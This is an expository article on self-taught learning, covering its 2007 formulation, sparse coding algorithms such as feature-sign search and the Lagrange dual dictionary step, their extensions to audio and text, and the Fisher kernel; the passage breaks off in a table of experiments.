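# Self-taught learning: learning general representations from unlabelled data before any specific task

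## The problem: few labelled examples and many unrelated unlabelled ones

Self-taught learning is a machine learning technique in which a system first learns a general way of describing its inputs from a lot of unlabelled data, then uses that description to learn a specific task from a few labelled examples. The unlabelled data can be unrelated to the task as long as it is the same type of data, such as images for an image task or sound for an audio task. Five researchers in Andrew Ng's group at Stanford University introduced the name and the problem at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2007. Today's language and vision models use a much broader form of the idea, called pre-training, in which developers train them on enormous general collections of data before anyone picks a specific task.

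*Self-Taught Learning* (Raina, Battle and colleagues, 2007) uses the example of a program that must tell photographs of elephants from photographs of rhinos, with only a handful of labelled examples of each. More labelled photographs would help, but they are hard to get. Unlabelled photographs of only these two animals are also hard to get, because almost any way of collecting them also reveals which animal each one shows. Anyone can download random images from the internet almost without limit, but probably none of them shows either animal. The problem is whether those images can still improve the program.

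Raina and colleagues thought unrelated photographs could help a program recognise elephants and rhinos because even random photographs contain basic visual patterns, such as edges, that also appear in photographs of those animals. A program that has learned to pick out edges from pictures of harbours and kitchens has less to learn from the few labelled photographs of animals. The researchers applied the same reasoning to other kinds of data, asking whether unlimited natural sounds could improve a program that identifies speakers, and whether unlimited news articles could improve one that separates emails about reviewing for one conference from emails about reviewing for another.

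### Labels, representations and classifiers

A label is the answer that the task requires, attached to an example. In this case it is the word "elephant" or "rhino". A classifier is a rule that takes an input and returns a label, and supervised learning means fitting that rule to labelled examples. This is difficult because a computer receives a photograph as a long list of pixel values, and a single pixel gives almost no information about which animal the photograph shows.

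Lee's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations* (2010), illustrates why representation matters with a set of photographs, some of which show motorcycles. When the photographs are plotted by the values of two pixels, the motorcycles are mixed in with the others. They separate when the plot instead uses whether each photograph contains a wheel and whether it contains handlebars. Values like these, which a system computes from the raw input and passes to the classifier, are called its representation, or features.

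For decades people designed features by hand. Lee lists more than a dozen such designs for images and sound, and objects that experts spend weeks to years tuning each one and that a feature built for one domain does not carry over to another. Self-taught learning replaces this tuning with learning from unlabelled data. In 2007 the group did this with sparse coding, which describes each input as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned set.

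Once a pre-trained model exists, the simplest way to use it on elephants and rhinos is to leave it alone. Run each labelled photograph through the model, record the numbers that come out, and train a classifier on those numbers. The model then supplies *frozen features*. Often the classifier is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers "elephant" if the total is above zero. Writing φ(x) for the features of photograph x, the rule is

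w · φ(x) + b > 0,

and training sets only the weights w and the constant b. Researchers call this a *linear probe*. In *fine-tuning*, by contrast, training continues through the whole model, so the labelled photographs change the features as well as the classifier.

The choice between fine-tuning and a linear probe depends partly on the number of labels. Fine-tuning can adapt general features to recognise details such as trunks and horns, but it adjusts far more parameters than there are labelled photographs, and with only ten photographs the model may memorise them. A linear probe leaves the representation unchanged, so it cannot repair a poor one. This can limit its accuracy as a classifier, but makes it useful for measuring how much the pre-training achieved by itself.

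The 2007 method uses frozen features. *Exponential Family Sparse Coding with Applications to Self-taught Learning* (Lee, Raina and colleagues, 2009) summarises it in three steps: learn patterns from the unlabelled data, hold them fixed while computing features for the labelled examples, and train a standard classifier on those features. The paper's example of such a classifier is the support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

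### The formal set-up

Lee and colleagues also give a precise statement of the problem. The learner receives m labelled pairs

(x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ),

which come independently from an unknown distribution D. Each y is one of K classes. With elephants and rhinos K is 2, and D covers the photographs, with their correct answers, that the finished program will face. The learner also receives k unlabelled inputs

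u₁, …, uₖ,

with k usually far larger than m. These must be of the same "input type" as the labelled ones, for instance images in the same format. They need not come from D, and they need not belong to any of the K classes. The aim is a classifier that makes few errors on new examples from D. How well the system describes harbours matters only so far as it helps with that.

Self-taught learning differs from other ways of learning in the data available to the learner. The table shows these differences for one example, the horses and goats from Raina and colleagues' comparison, which Sharma and Agrawal (2014) describe in *Image Classification Using Self-taught Learning For Feature Discovery*.

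| Setting | Data besides the few labelled elephants and rhinos |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning | None |
| Semi-supervised learning | Unlabelled photographs of elephants and rhinos |
| Multi-task learning | Labelled photographs for other tasks, such as horses against goats, which the system learns at the same time |
| Ordinary transfer learning | Labelled photographs for another task, such as horses against goats, which the system learns beforehand |
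| Self-taught learning | Unlabelled photographs of anything |

Semi-supervised learning seems closest to self-taught learning because it also combines labelled and unlabelled data, but most of its methods fail when the unlabelled images are random. Lee describes the cluster assumption these methods usually rely on, which is that the boundary between two classes should run through regions with few examples. A thousand unlabelled images of elephants and rhinos should form two clusters, and a few labels are enough to identify which animal each cluster contains. Any clusters in a thousand images of harbours and kitchens would have no bearing on the boundary between elephants and rhinos.

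Ordinary transfer learning allows the subject to change, but it is usually understood to move knowledge from one labelled task to another. *Recent Advances in Transfer Learning for Cross-Dataset Visual Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2017), a survey of image recognition, defines a domain as a space of inputs with a probability distribution over them, and a task as a set of labels with the function that links inputs to labels. Transfer learning then means using knowledge from a source domain and source task to improve prediction in a target domain, where either the domains or the tasks differ. In self-taught learning, the random photographs form a source domain, but they have no labels, so there is no source task.

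### Transfer learning before 2007

Reusing what a system learned on one problem was an old idea by then. *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) traces it to a paper by Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi, about fifteen years before the work that researchers usually credit. Bozinovski is claiming priority for his own work, but the mathematics is clear and shows how earlier learning can hurt as well as help.

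Take a simple network that must put a pattern e in class E and a pattern f in class F. It scores each class with a weighted sum and picks the higher score. Whenever it gets e wrong, the teacher adds e to the weights of class E, and likewise for f and F. If the teacher has made p such corrections for e and r for f, the network classifies e correctly when

(e · e) p − (e · f) r > s_F(e) − s_E(e).

The products on the left measure how much the patterns overlap. If e and f are similar, each correction for f also raises the score that class F gives to e, so similar patterns interfere with each other. On the right, s_E(e) and s_F(e) are the scores that e had before this task began, which come entirely from the earlier task. For a blank network the right-hand side is zero. If the earlier task left e leaning towards class E, the right-hand side is negative and the network needs fewer corrections,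 which Bozinovski calls positive transfer. If e leans towards F, the network needs more corrections than a blank one, which is negative transfer.

By 1992 researchers were transferring weights between larger networks. In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, Pratt started a network for a new problem from the weights of one trained on a related problem, a precursor to fine-tuning. Pratt added a step that estimated how useful each transferred part would be and rescaled its weights accordingly. The resulting networks learned significantly faster than randomly initialised ones.

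In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1996), Thrun added a representation learned on some objects for use on others. In the experiments, a program had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one image of each. Some methods also had 100 images of each of five other objects: a bottle, a hammer, a hat, a Coke can and a book. None of these images showed a shoe or sunglasses, so they could not serve as extra examples of either. Thrun used them to train a neural network to produce similar features for two images of the same object and dissimilar features for images of different objects. A simple method then classified each new image by how close its features were to those of the known images.

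That simple method was 60.4% accurate on raw images, where guessing gets 50%, and 74.4% accurate on the learned features. Results varied widely around the 74.4% average (±18.5 points), but two other methods that drew on the five objects also reached about 75%. The gap narrowed with more labels. With 20 training examples, the best transfer method reached 90.8%, and an ordinary neural network without transfer reached 88.4%. So the benefit was largest when labels were scarcest, which is the situation self-taught learning is for. Thrun also noted that the approach depends on the tasks being suitably related.

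Multi-task learning, which Rich Caruana described at length in 1997, trains one network on several tasks at once instead of one after another. As Lee explains, the tasks share the network's intermediate features, so examples for each task help shape the features for all of them. Thrun had tried a method of this sort on the shoe and sunglasses, with one output for each object. It reached 62.1%, hardly better than the 59.7% of a network that learned the shoe alone.

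All of this work still needed labels for the other tasks. In 2005, Rie Ando and Tong Zhang avoided this by building artificial prediction tasks from unlabelled text, where the answers came from the text itself. Lee reports that training on these tasks improved results on the real, labelled task. Of all the work before 2007, this most resembles how language models are now trained.

### Why the Stanford group wanted something else

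Ng's group thought that each of these approaches still depended on data that was hard to get. *Shift-Invariant Sparse Coding for Audio Classification* (Grosse, Raina and colleagues, 2012, but written in the same year as the original proposal) illustrates this with two speakers, Adam and Bob. To tell their voices apart, a semi-supervised method needs more unlabelled recordings of Adam and Bob themselves. It is hard to imagine collecting those without also learning who is talking, unless one eavesdrops on their conversations. Ordinary transfer learning needs labelled recordings from some other speech task, so somebody still has to label data. Thrun's program, for example, needed one image of a shoe, but it first needed 500 labelled images of five other objects.

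Ando and Zhang's method avoids this objection but is open to another. Grosse and colleagues describe such artificial tasks as the product of "ingenious hand-engineered heuristics". Lee adds that the choice of tasks strongly affects the results, and that the heuristics suited language but had no obvious equivalent for other kinds of data. This criticism is fair to the method as it stood in 2005, but weaker against the general idea, since people later found good artificial tasks for images and sound.

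A closer rival that gets less attention is the Universum, a 2006 method in which Jason Weston and colleagues had already used unlabelled examples that belonged to neither class. They assumed that such examples lie between the two classes, near the boundary. Lee thought this assumption fairly restrictive, which seems right for random photographs, since there is no particular reason for a photograph of a kitchen to fall halfway between elephants and rhinos. So the 2007 paper was not the first to use data from outside the task's classes, but Raina and colleagues made the broader claim that nobody yet had a general, principled framework for such data.

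Grosse and colleagues point out that a worse learning algorithm with more data can often beat a better one with less, and unlabelled recordings are easy to get from radio broadcasts or the internet. A random clip surely gives a program less information about Adam and Bob than a labelled clip of Adam does, so their argument depends on having enough unlabelled clips to make up the difference.

Whether self-taught learning works depends on two separate claims. The first is that features learned without labels are useful for classification. This is not guaranteed, because a system that learns to describe photographs compactly may mostly describe sky and grass, and capture very little of what distinguishes an elephant from a rhino. The second is that such features remain useful when the unlabelled data are unrelated to the task. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumes some higher-level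 representation stays the same from one dataset to the next. If a program pre-trained on unlabelled images of elephants and rhinos beat one that used raw pixels, that would support the first claim, but it would not show whether images of harbours and kitchens would have worked as well.

Unlabelled data can be more or less related to the task. Lee and colleagues describe it as "only mildly related", which is more cautious than "unrelated". The argument from edges needs at least a mild relation, because the unlabelled images must share edges with the labelled ones. Television static, for example, has no edges in common with a picture of an elephant.

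## Learning a dictionary of patterns from unlabelled data

The Stanford group used sparse coding, a method from neuroscience, to learn patterns such as edges from unlabelled images without defining them in advance. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond only to a light or dark bar at a particular position, angle and width. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), asked whether one principle could explain this. They conjectured that any natural image can be described with a few patterns from a large stock, and found that an algorithm searching for such descriptions learned patterns much like the bars these cells respond to. Lee, Battle and colleagues, in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* (2006), made the computation fast enough for large stocks of patterns, and self-taught learning used their version.

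### The objective

Take a patch of 14 × 14 pixels from a photograph and write it as a list u of 196 brightness values. Sparse coding approximates the list with a weighted sum:

u ≈ s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ

Each bⱼ, called a basis vector, is a pattern the same size as the patch. The n patterns form the dictionary. The weights s₁, …, sₙ form the code for this patch, and most of them are zero. Lee's thesis gives the example of a patch made of 0.8 of one edge, 0.3 of another and 0.5 of a third, so three weights and their positions in the code replace 196 pixel values.

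The learner has to find both the patterns and the codes. Given k unlabelled inputs u₁, …, uₖ, it minimises

Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − Σⱼ sᵢⱼbⱼ‖² + γ Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢⱼ|, subject to ‖bⱼ‖² ≤ c for every j.

The squared term measures how far each reconstruction is from the original input. The term with γ is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all the weights. A larger γ gives smaller weights but worse reconstructions. The condition at the end limits the length of each pattern. Without it, the learner could keep doubling every pattern and halving every weight, which would halve the penalty each time without changing the reconstructions.

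The same objective can be derived from a probability model, which will be useful for text. Suppose each input is a weighted sum of patterns plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and each weight has a prior probability proportional to exp(−β|s|), which peaks sharply at zero. The most probable dictionary and codes then minimise this objective, with γ = 2σ²β. The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise and the L1 penalty from the prior.

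### Why the penalty produces zeros

Consider a single pattern of length 1, and let r be the weight that would reconstruct the input best, taking r as positive. With the penalty, the learner minimises (r − s)² + γ|s|. The solution is

s = r − γ/2 if r is larger than γ/2, and s = 0 otherwise.

The L1 penalty sets small weights to exactly zero and shrinks large ones by a fixed amount. A penalty on the square of the weight, γs², gives s = r/(1 + γ), which is zero only when r is. With r = 0.15 and γ = 0.4, the L1 penalty gives 0 and the squared penalty gives about 0.107. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) compares the penalties to forces. The L1 penalty pulls a weight towards zero with constant strength, while the pull of the squared penalty weakens as the weight gets smaller, so the weight doesn't reach zero.

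This formula holds for a whole dictionary only if the patterns are at right angles to each other. For other dictionaries, Mairal and colleagues note that raising the penalty usually produces more zeros, but occasionally produces fewer. Limiting the number of non-zero weights would be more direct, but finding the best code is then NP-hard for general dictionaries, so no known efficient method works in every case.

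### More patterns than dimensions

A dictionary can hold more patterns than the input has numbers. Researchers call such a dictionary overcomplete. The smallest interesting case has inputs of two numbers and three patterns:

b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (0, 1), b₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

Take the input x = (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly twice b₃. With b₁ and b₂ alone, only one code reconstructs it perfectly. Adding b₃ creates infinitely many, including these three:

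| Code | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2.8 | 4 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 2.4 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 4 |

Choosing a code therefore requires a criterion other than reconstruction error. Among the perfect reconstructions, (0, 0, 2) has the smallest sum of absolute values and uses one pattern, while (0.6, 0.8, 1) has the smallest sum of squares and uses all three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this geometrically. The perfect codes lie on a straight line in three-dimensional space, and the smallest code by either measure is the point where a shape growing outwards from the origin first touches that line. The shape for absolute values has corners on the axes, where some weights are zero, and it first touches the line at a corner. The shape for squares is a sphere, which has no corners and tends to touch the line where every weight is non-zero.

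A large dictionary is useful because it can include specialised patterns. An input that points along b₃ needs only one weight if b₃ is in the dictionary, and two if it isn't. A 14 × 14 patch has 196 dimensions, and Lee's thesis reports a dictionary of 1,024 patterns for such patches, which leaves room for edges at many positions and angles. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, can learn at most 196 patterns for these patches because its patterns must all be at right angles to each other.

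The 1996 experiment used 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels, so its dictionary was smaller than its input. Olshausen and Field (1997) then studied dictionaries larger than the input in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

### Finding the codes

The objective is not convex in the dictionary and the codes together, but it is convex in either one when the other is held fixed, so any local minimum of that smaller problem is also a global minimum. Lee and colleagues therefore alternate between finding the best codes for the current dictionary and finding the best dictionary for those codes. The objective never increases, but the procedure may still settle on a dictionary that is not the best possible because the full problem is not convex.

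Olshausen and Field had also alternated, using gradient methods for both halves. These methods follow the slope of the cost, and the absolute value has no slope at zero, which is exactly where most of the weights should end up. Lee and colleagues' *feature-sign search* avoids this difficulty. If someone knew in advance whether each weight was positive, negative or zero, they could replace |s| with s, −s or 0. The cost would then be an ordinary quadratic, which a formula can solve. The algorithm guesses the signs and corrects the guess as it goes:

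1. Start with every weight at zero and an empty "active set" of weights that may be non-zero.
2. Among the zero weights, find the one for which the slope of the reconstruction error is steepest. If the slope is steeper than γ, add this weight to the active set, with the sign that reduces the error.
3. Solve the quadratic for the active weights alone:

   ŝ = (B̂ᵀB̂)⁻¹(B̂ᵀx − γθ/2)

Here B̂ contains the active patterns as columns and θ contains their signs. Compute the objective at ŝ and at every point between the current weights and ŝ where a weight changes sign. Move to the point with the lowest value and remove any weight that has reached zero from the active set.
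4. Check that the slope of the error plus γ times the weight's sign is zero for every non-zero weight. If not, repeat step 3. Then check that the slope of the error is at most γ in absolute value for every zero weight. If not, return to step 2. If both conditions hold, stop.

Take the three patterns above with x = (1.2, 1.6) and γ = 0.4. The slope of the error for weight j is −2bⱼ · (x − Bs), where Bs is the current reconstruction. With every weight at zero, the slopes are

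−2.4 for b₁, −3.2 for b₂ and −4.0 for b₃.

The steepest is the slope for b₃, and it is far steeper than 0.4, so b₃ enters the active set with a positive sign. Since b₃ · b₃ = 1 and b₃ · x = 2, the formula gives

ŝ₃ = 2 − 0.4/2 = 1.8.

No weight changes sign on the way from 0 to 1.8, so the new code is (0, 0, 1.8). The reconstruction is (1.08, 1.44), which differs from the input by (0.12, 0.16). The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the objective is 0.76, down from 4 when every weight was zero.

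The slope for b₃ is now −0.4, and adding 0.4 gives zero, as the condition for non-zero weights requires. The slopes for b₁ and b₂ are −0.24 and −0.32, both within the limit of 0.4. Both conditions hold, so the search stops after one step with the best possible code. The best code that uses only b₁ and b₂ is (1.0, 1.4, 0), with an error of 0.08 and a penalty of 0.96, for a total of 1.04.

The search can also correct a poor starting code, such as (1.0, 1.4, 0). The slope for b₃ is −0.56, which is too steep for its weight to stay at zero, so b₃ joins the active set. Three patterns in two dimensions are not independent, so the formula in step 3 has no unique answer. Lee and colleagues handle this case by shifting weight between the patterns, without changing the reconstruction, until some weight reaches zero. This gives roughly (0, 0.07, 1.67), with an objective value of about 0.773. Solving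 again for b₂ and b₃ would make the weight on b₂ negative, so the search stops where that weight reaches zero, at (0, 0, 1.75), with an objective value of 0.7625. One more step with b₃ alone gives (0, 0, 1.8).

Lee and colleagues prove that feature-sign search always finds the best code in a finite number of steps. Each step lowers the objective function, so the search never repeats any of the finitely many combinations of active set and signs. The proof does not guarantee that the search will be fast, since n weights allow up to 3ⁿ combinations of signs. In practice it is fast when the best code has few non-zero weights.

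### Finding the dictionary

With the codes fixed, the remaining task is to choose patterns that minimise the reconstruction error without exceeding the length limit. Lee and colleagues use a *Lagrange dual*, which replaces each limit with a price. Let U contain the inputs as columns, let S contain their codes, and let Λ be a diagonal matrix with one price λⱼ ≥ 0 for each pattern. For given prices, the best dictionary is

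B = USᵀ(SSᵀ + Λ)⁻¹.

A pattern that is too long needs a larger penalty on its length, and one that is shorter than the limit needs a smaller penalty or none. Once the penalties are right, the formula gives the dictionary. Finding the penalties is much easier than adjusting the patterns directly, because a dictionary of 1,000 patterns with 1,000 numbers each has a million entries but only 1,000 penalties.

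In the small example, suppose that (1.2, 1.6) is the only input and that c = 1. Its code puts a weight of 1.8 on b₃. With no price, the best b₃ would be x/1.8, or about (0.67, 0.89), which reconstructs the input perfectly but has length 1.11. A price of 0.36 brings the length down to exactly 1:

b₃ = 1.8x / (1.8² + 0.36) = x/2 = (0.6, 0.8).

This is the pattern that b₃ already was, so another round would change nothing and the alternation has converged.

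Lee's thesis compares the speed of different pairings of methods on 1,000 inputs of each kind, starting from random dictionaries. LARS (least angle regression) is an established method for finding the codes. The table gives the seconds each pairing took to come within 1% of the best objective value that any pairing reached.

| Codes / dictionary | Natural images | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
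| Feature-sign / Lagrange dual | 260.0 | 248.2 | 186.6 |
| LARS / Lagrange dual | 666.7 | 1,697.7 | 1,254.6 |
| Feature-sign / gradient descent | 1,093.9 | 1,280.3 | 933.2 |
| LARS / gradient descent | 13,085.1 | 17,219.0 | 11,022.8 |

On natural images, the new pairing was about 50 times faster than the slowest one, partly because the dictionary changes little between later rounds, so feature-sign search can start from the previous codes, while LARS must start from zero. With the new methods, learning 1,024 patterns of 14 × 14 pixels took about two hours, and learning 2,000 patterns of 20 × 20 pixels took about ten. Gradient descent on the dictionary had produced no reasonable patterns after 24 hours.

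### Why image patches yield edges

Olshausen and Field trained their 192 patterns on patches from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American Northwest. The patterns began as random noise, but after about 400,000 patches almost all had become short stripes of light and dark, each at its own position, angle and scale. They matched the bars that cells in the visual cortex prefer well, but not exactly. For example, the patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, while the cells' preferred bars are about twice as long as wide.

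Stripes and edges describe photographs efficiently because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, except along the lines where one surface meets another. Such a boundary affects dozens of pixels in a patch, so a dictionary of single pixels would need dozens of weights to describe it. A dictionary with an edge at the right position and angle needs only one or two. The penalty favours codes that use few weights, so over many patches the dictionary fills up with edges.

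Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images suggest that the edges came from the images rather than from the algorithm. When they built images from a few bright pixels, the algorithm learned single pixels. When they built images from a few gratings, which are regular stripes across the whole picture, it learned gratings.

The researchers also tried PCA on natural photographs, and it did not find edges. Most of its patterns spread over the whole patch. PCA uses only the relations between pairs of pixels, while an edge is an alignment of many pixels at once. Olshausen and Field (1996) make the general point in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that pairwise statistics miss much of the structure in natural images. PCA produced patterns that looked the same from images in which the researchers had scrambled the alignments but kept the overall mix of coarse and fine detail.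 So whether edges can be learned from unlabelled photographs depends on the method.

Different kinds of objects share the same edges because each patch is so small. In a 14 × 14 patch, an elephant's back against the sky and a harbour wall against the water both look like a dark region meeting a light one. Raina and colleagues' argument for using random images depends on this similarity. It also limits the codes, since a patch that looks the same on both objects cannot identify either. A classifier has to identify the object from how edges combine across the whole image.

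Lee gives another reason to expect sparse codes to work when the subject changes. In PCA, each feature is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels. In sparse coding, the patterns compete to explain the input, and the sparsity penalty removes weak matches, which should make the code less sensitive to noise and to differences between the unlabelled and labelled data. This is plausible, but only experiments on labelled tasks can test it.

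### Sounds that can start at any moment

Sparse coding works less well on sound, because the same sound can occur at any time. If a dictionary contains a vowel that starts 50 milliseconds into a clip, the pattern does not match the same vowel at 60 milliseconds. Ordinary sparse coding has to learn a separate pattern for every starting time. *Shift-invariant sparse coding* learns each sound once and lets it start anywhere. Grosse and colleagues write the input as

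x ≈ Σⱼ bⱼ ∗ sⱼ,

where each sⱼ is now a whole list of weights, one for each possible starting time. The star stands for convolution, which places a copy of the pattern at each starting time, multiplies it by the weight for that time and adds up the copies. For instance, the pattern (1, 2) with the weights (0, 0, 3, 0) produces the signal (0, 0, 3, 6, 0). If the sound comes one step earlier, the 3 moves one place to the left and nothing else changes. The objective is otherwise the same as before:

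minimise ‖x − Σⱼ bⱼ ∗ sⱼ‖² + γ Σⱼ Σₜ |sⱼₜ|, subject to ‖bⱼ‖² ≤ c,

with the first two sums taken over all the unlabelled clips during learning.

The weights are hard to compute because there are so many of them. Half a second of speech at 16,000 samples per second has 8,000 samples. A pattern lasting 100 milliseconds has 1,600 samples and can start at 6,401 different points, so even 32 patterns need about 205,000 weights for a single clip. A pattern is also almost identical to itself shifted by one sample, so it is hard to tell which of two neighbouring weights should be non-zero. Earlier programs used rules of thumb to pick a subset of the weights and set the rest to zero.

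Grosse and colleagues solve for all the weights exactly. Their version of feature-sign search adds up to 300 promising weights to the active set at a time, solves for them, and repeats until the slope for every remaining weight is below the penalty. They solve long recordings one time window after another, because computation grows with the cube of the number of non-zero weights. Two passes through the recording came within a tiny fraction of a percent of the best objective value. On one second of speech, the exact method took 8 seconds to get within 1% of the best value, and the fastest alternative took 40. Both heuristics they tested converged to worse solutions.

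The dictionary step needs a different trick, because each number in a pattern now affects the reconstruction at many times. Grosse and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a mix of frequencies. Convolution then becomes ordinary multiplication, frequency by frequency, and the lengths of the patterns change only by a known constant factor. For each frequency f, the best patterns are

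b̂_f = (Ŝ_f*Ŝ_f + Λ)⁻¹Ŝ_f*x̂_f,

where the hats mark Fourier transforms, Ŝ_f* is the conjugate transpose of Ŝ_f, and Λ again holds one price per pattern. This is the earlier dictionary formula applied to one frequency at a time. In a test on images, which also have patterns that can appear anywhere, the combined method reached in 10 minutes a cost that the best alternative took more than two hours to reach.

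### Word counts and other data that are not Gaussian

The squared error in sparse coding is poorly suited to text, which programs often represent as a list of counts, one for each word in a vocabulary. Squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise, which allows fractions and negative numbers, but word counts are non-negative whole numbers. Squared error also depends only on the size of a difference, so it penalizes a count of 2 when the model predicts 1 as much as a count of 21 when the model predicts 20, although the second difference is hardly surprising.

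Lee and colleagues proposed *exponential family sparse coding* in 2009 to fix this. The exponential family is a broad class of probability distributions of the form

P(x | η) = h(x) exp(η · T(x) − a(η)),

in which η is a parameter and the functions h, T and a determine which distribution it is. For the three cases here, T(x) is simply x. The model sets η = Σⱼ sⱼbⱼ, so the sparse sum of patterns now sets the parameter of a distribution instead of approximating the data directly.

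| Data | Distribution | a(η) for each entry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers, such as pixel values | Gaussian | η²/2 | η |
| Whether a word appears (0 or 1) | Bernoulli | log(1 + e^η) | 1/(1 + e^−η) |
| How often a word appears | Poisson | e^η | e^η |

Taking negative logarithms and dropping the term that does not depend on the code gives the cost for one input:

Σᵢ [a(ηᵢ) − xᵢηᵢ] + β Σⱼ |sⱼ|.

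In the Gaussian case, η²/2 − xη equals (x − η)²/2 minus a constant, so the original method is a special case. In the Poisson case, the loss above a perfect fit is about 0.39 when a word appears twice and its expected count is 1, and about 0.025 when it appears 21 times and its expected count is 20. The expected count is never negative, and patterns now combine by multiplication. A pattern that adds 0.69 to the entry for "museum" doubles that word's expected count.

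The new cost is no longer quadratic, so feature-sign search cannot solve it directly. Lee and colleagues replace it, near the current code, with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature. For a new code s′, this is

½ Σᵢ Λᵢ (zᵢ − (Bs′)ᵢ)², with Λᵢ = a″(ηᵢ) and zᵢ = ηᵢ + (xᵢ − a′(ηᵢ))/Λᵢ.

(The published formula leaves out the ½.) This is a squared error with a different weight on each entry, and feature-sign search can minimise it together with the penalty. The algorithm moves towards the solution, builds a new quadratic there and repeats. It has to check how far to move, because the quadratic can be inaccurate far from the point where it was built. For a word with an expected count of 1 that appears three times, the quadratic is lowest at η = 2, an expected count of 7.4, but the right value is η = log 3, or about 1.1.

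With 1,000 patterns and 3,891 entries per input, this method took 108 to 117 seconds to find the codes for 50 documents, while the fastest of five other methods took 653 to 787 seconds. Its speed advantage depends on the solutions having few non-zero weights. It was fastest on only six of 14 standard classification datasets, where the best solutions often had many non-zero weights.

Lee and colleagues learned 600 patterns from 470,000 unlabelled Reuters news articles. One of the Poisson patterns they chose to show gives its highest weights to the word stems for "actor", "actress", "film", "comedy" and "star". Another combines "paint", "picture", "portrait" and "museum" with the less obvious "rule". These groups of related words serve as basic features of documents, as edges do for photographs. The same method applies to other counts, such as those a laser scanner produces when it measures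 the shapes of cars and trees.

Researchers now also learn sparse dictionaries from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to find patterns that people can interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, traces the approach back to Olshausen and Field. Solving a separate optimisation problem for every input would be too slow at this scale, so researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that computes the code in one step. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that classical dictionary learning often recovers the same patterns each time, which makes its results easier to trust, but ordinary sparse autoencoders do not guarantee this.

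## Using the dictionary to classify, and what the first experiments found

A dictionary learned from unlabelled data can describe any new input of the same type, including the few labelled ones. In symbols, the three steps that Lee and colleagues give for the 2007 procedure are:

1. Learn the patterns b₁, …, bₙ from the unlabelled inputs by minimising the sparse coding objective.
2. Hold the patterns fixed and compute a code for each labelled input x:

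   ŝ(x) = the s that minimises ‖x − Σⱼ sⱼbⱼ‖² + γ Σⱼ |sⱼ|

3. Train a standard classifier, such as a support vector machine, on the pairs (ŝ(x₁), y₁), …, (ŝ(xₘ), yₘ).

To label a new input, the program computes its code with the same dictionary and passes the code to the classifier.

A simple text example shows why this can help. Suppose a classifier must separate web pages about film from pages about painting, with two labelled pages of each. One of the film pages contains the word "actor", but none of the four contains "comedy". A linear classifier trained on word counts will give "comedy" a weight of zero, so the word does not help it classify a new page. But a dictionary learned from news articles may contain a pattern with high weights on "actor", "film" and "comedy". The labelled page and a new page containing "comedy" will then both have a non-zero weight on that pattern, so what the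 classifier learns from the first applies to the second.

The dictionary describes patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and a photograph contains many patches, each with its own code. The program has to summarise these codes before it can train a classifier on whole photographs, for instance by recording the largest weight each pattern received in each region of the photograph.

The procedure doesn't use the labels until step 3, so nothing in step 1 favours patterns that separate the classes. In *Supervised Self-taught Learning*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2009) argued that such a dictionary may mislead the classifier. They combined the three steps into one optimisation problem so that the labels could shape the dictionary too. However, the resulting dictionary is specific to one task, whereas the 2007 procedure can reuse a single dictionary for many.

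### The Fisher kernel

A support vector machine can work with just a number measuring how similar each pair of examples is, without the features themselves. The function that computes this number is called a kernel. The simplest is the linear kernel, the inner product of the two examples' codes. Raina and colleagues derived another kernel from the sparse coding model.

They used a general method called the Fisher kernel. It starts with a probability model of the data and computes, for each input, how the model's parameters would have to change to make that input more probable. Two inputs are considered similar if they require the same change.

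In sparse coding, the parameters are the patterns in the dictionary B. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the log-probability of an input and its best code is

log P(x, ŝ | B) = −‖x − Bŝ‖² / 2σ² − β Σⱼ |ŝⱼ| + constant.

Write r = x − Bŝ for the residual, which is the part of the input that the code fails to reconstruct. The slope of the log-probability with respect to pattern bⱼ is then

ŝⱼ r / σ².

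Each pattern should move towards the residual in proportion to its weight in the code, and patterns with zero weight should stay where they are. Multiplying the slopes for two inputs x and x′ entry by entry and adding up the products gives, apart from a constant factor,

K(x, x′) = (ŝ · ŝ′)(r · r′).

The factor on the left is the linear kernel. The one on the right compares what the dictionary missed in each input. (The exact probability of x would average over all possible codes. This version uses only the most probable one.)

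The residuals in the Fisher kernel can let a classifier separate inputs that have the same code. For example, with a dictionary containing the single pattern (1, 0) and a penalty of γ = 0.4, the inputs (2.2, 1) and (2.2, −1) both have the code 2.0, so the linear kernel treats them as identical. Their residuals are (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), and the Fisher kernel gives 4 × (0.04 − 1) = −3.84 for the pair, compared with 4 × 1.04 = 4.16 for either input with itself.

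The kernel also takes little computation. With 1,024 patterns for 14 × 14 patches, the slopes for one patch fill a table of 200,704 numbers, but the formula replaces that table with two short inner products.

### Six pairs of source and target

Raina and colleagues tried the method on six target tasks, each with unlabelled data from outside the task.

| Unlabelled source data | Target task | Classes | Raw input |
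|---|---|---|---|
| 10 photographs of outdoor scenes | Objects in Caltech-101, a standard set of labelled photographs | 101 | 14 × 14 pixel patches |
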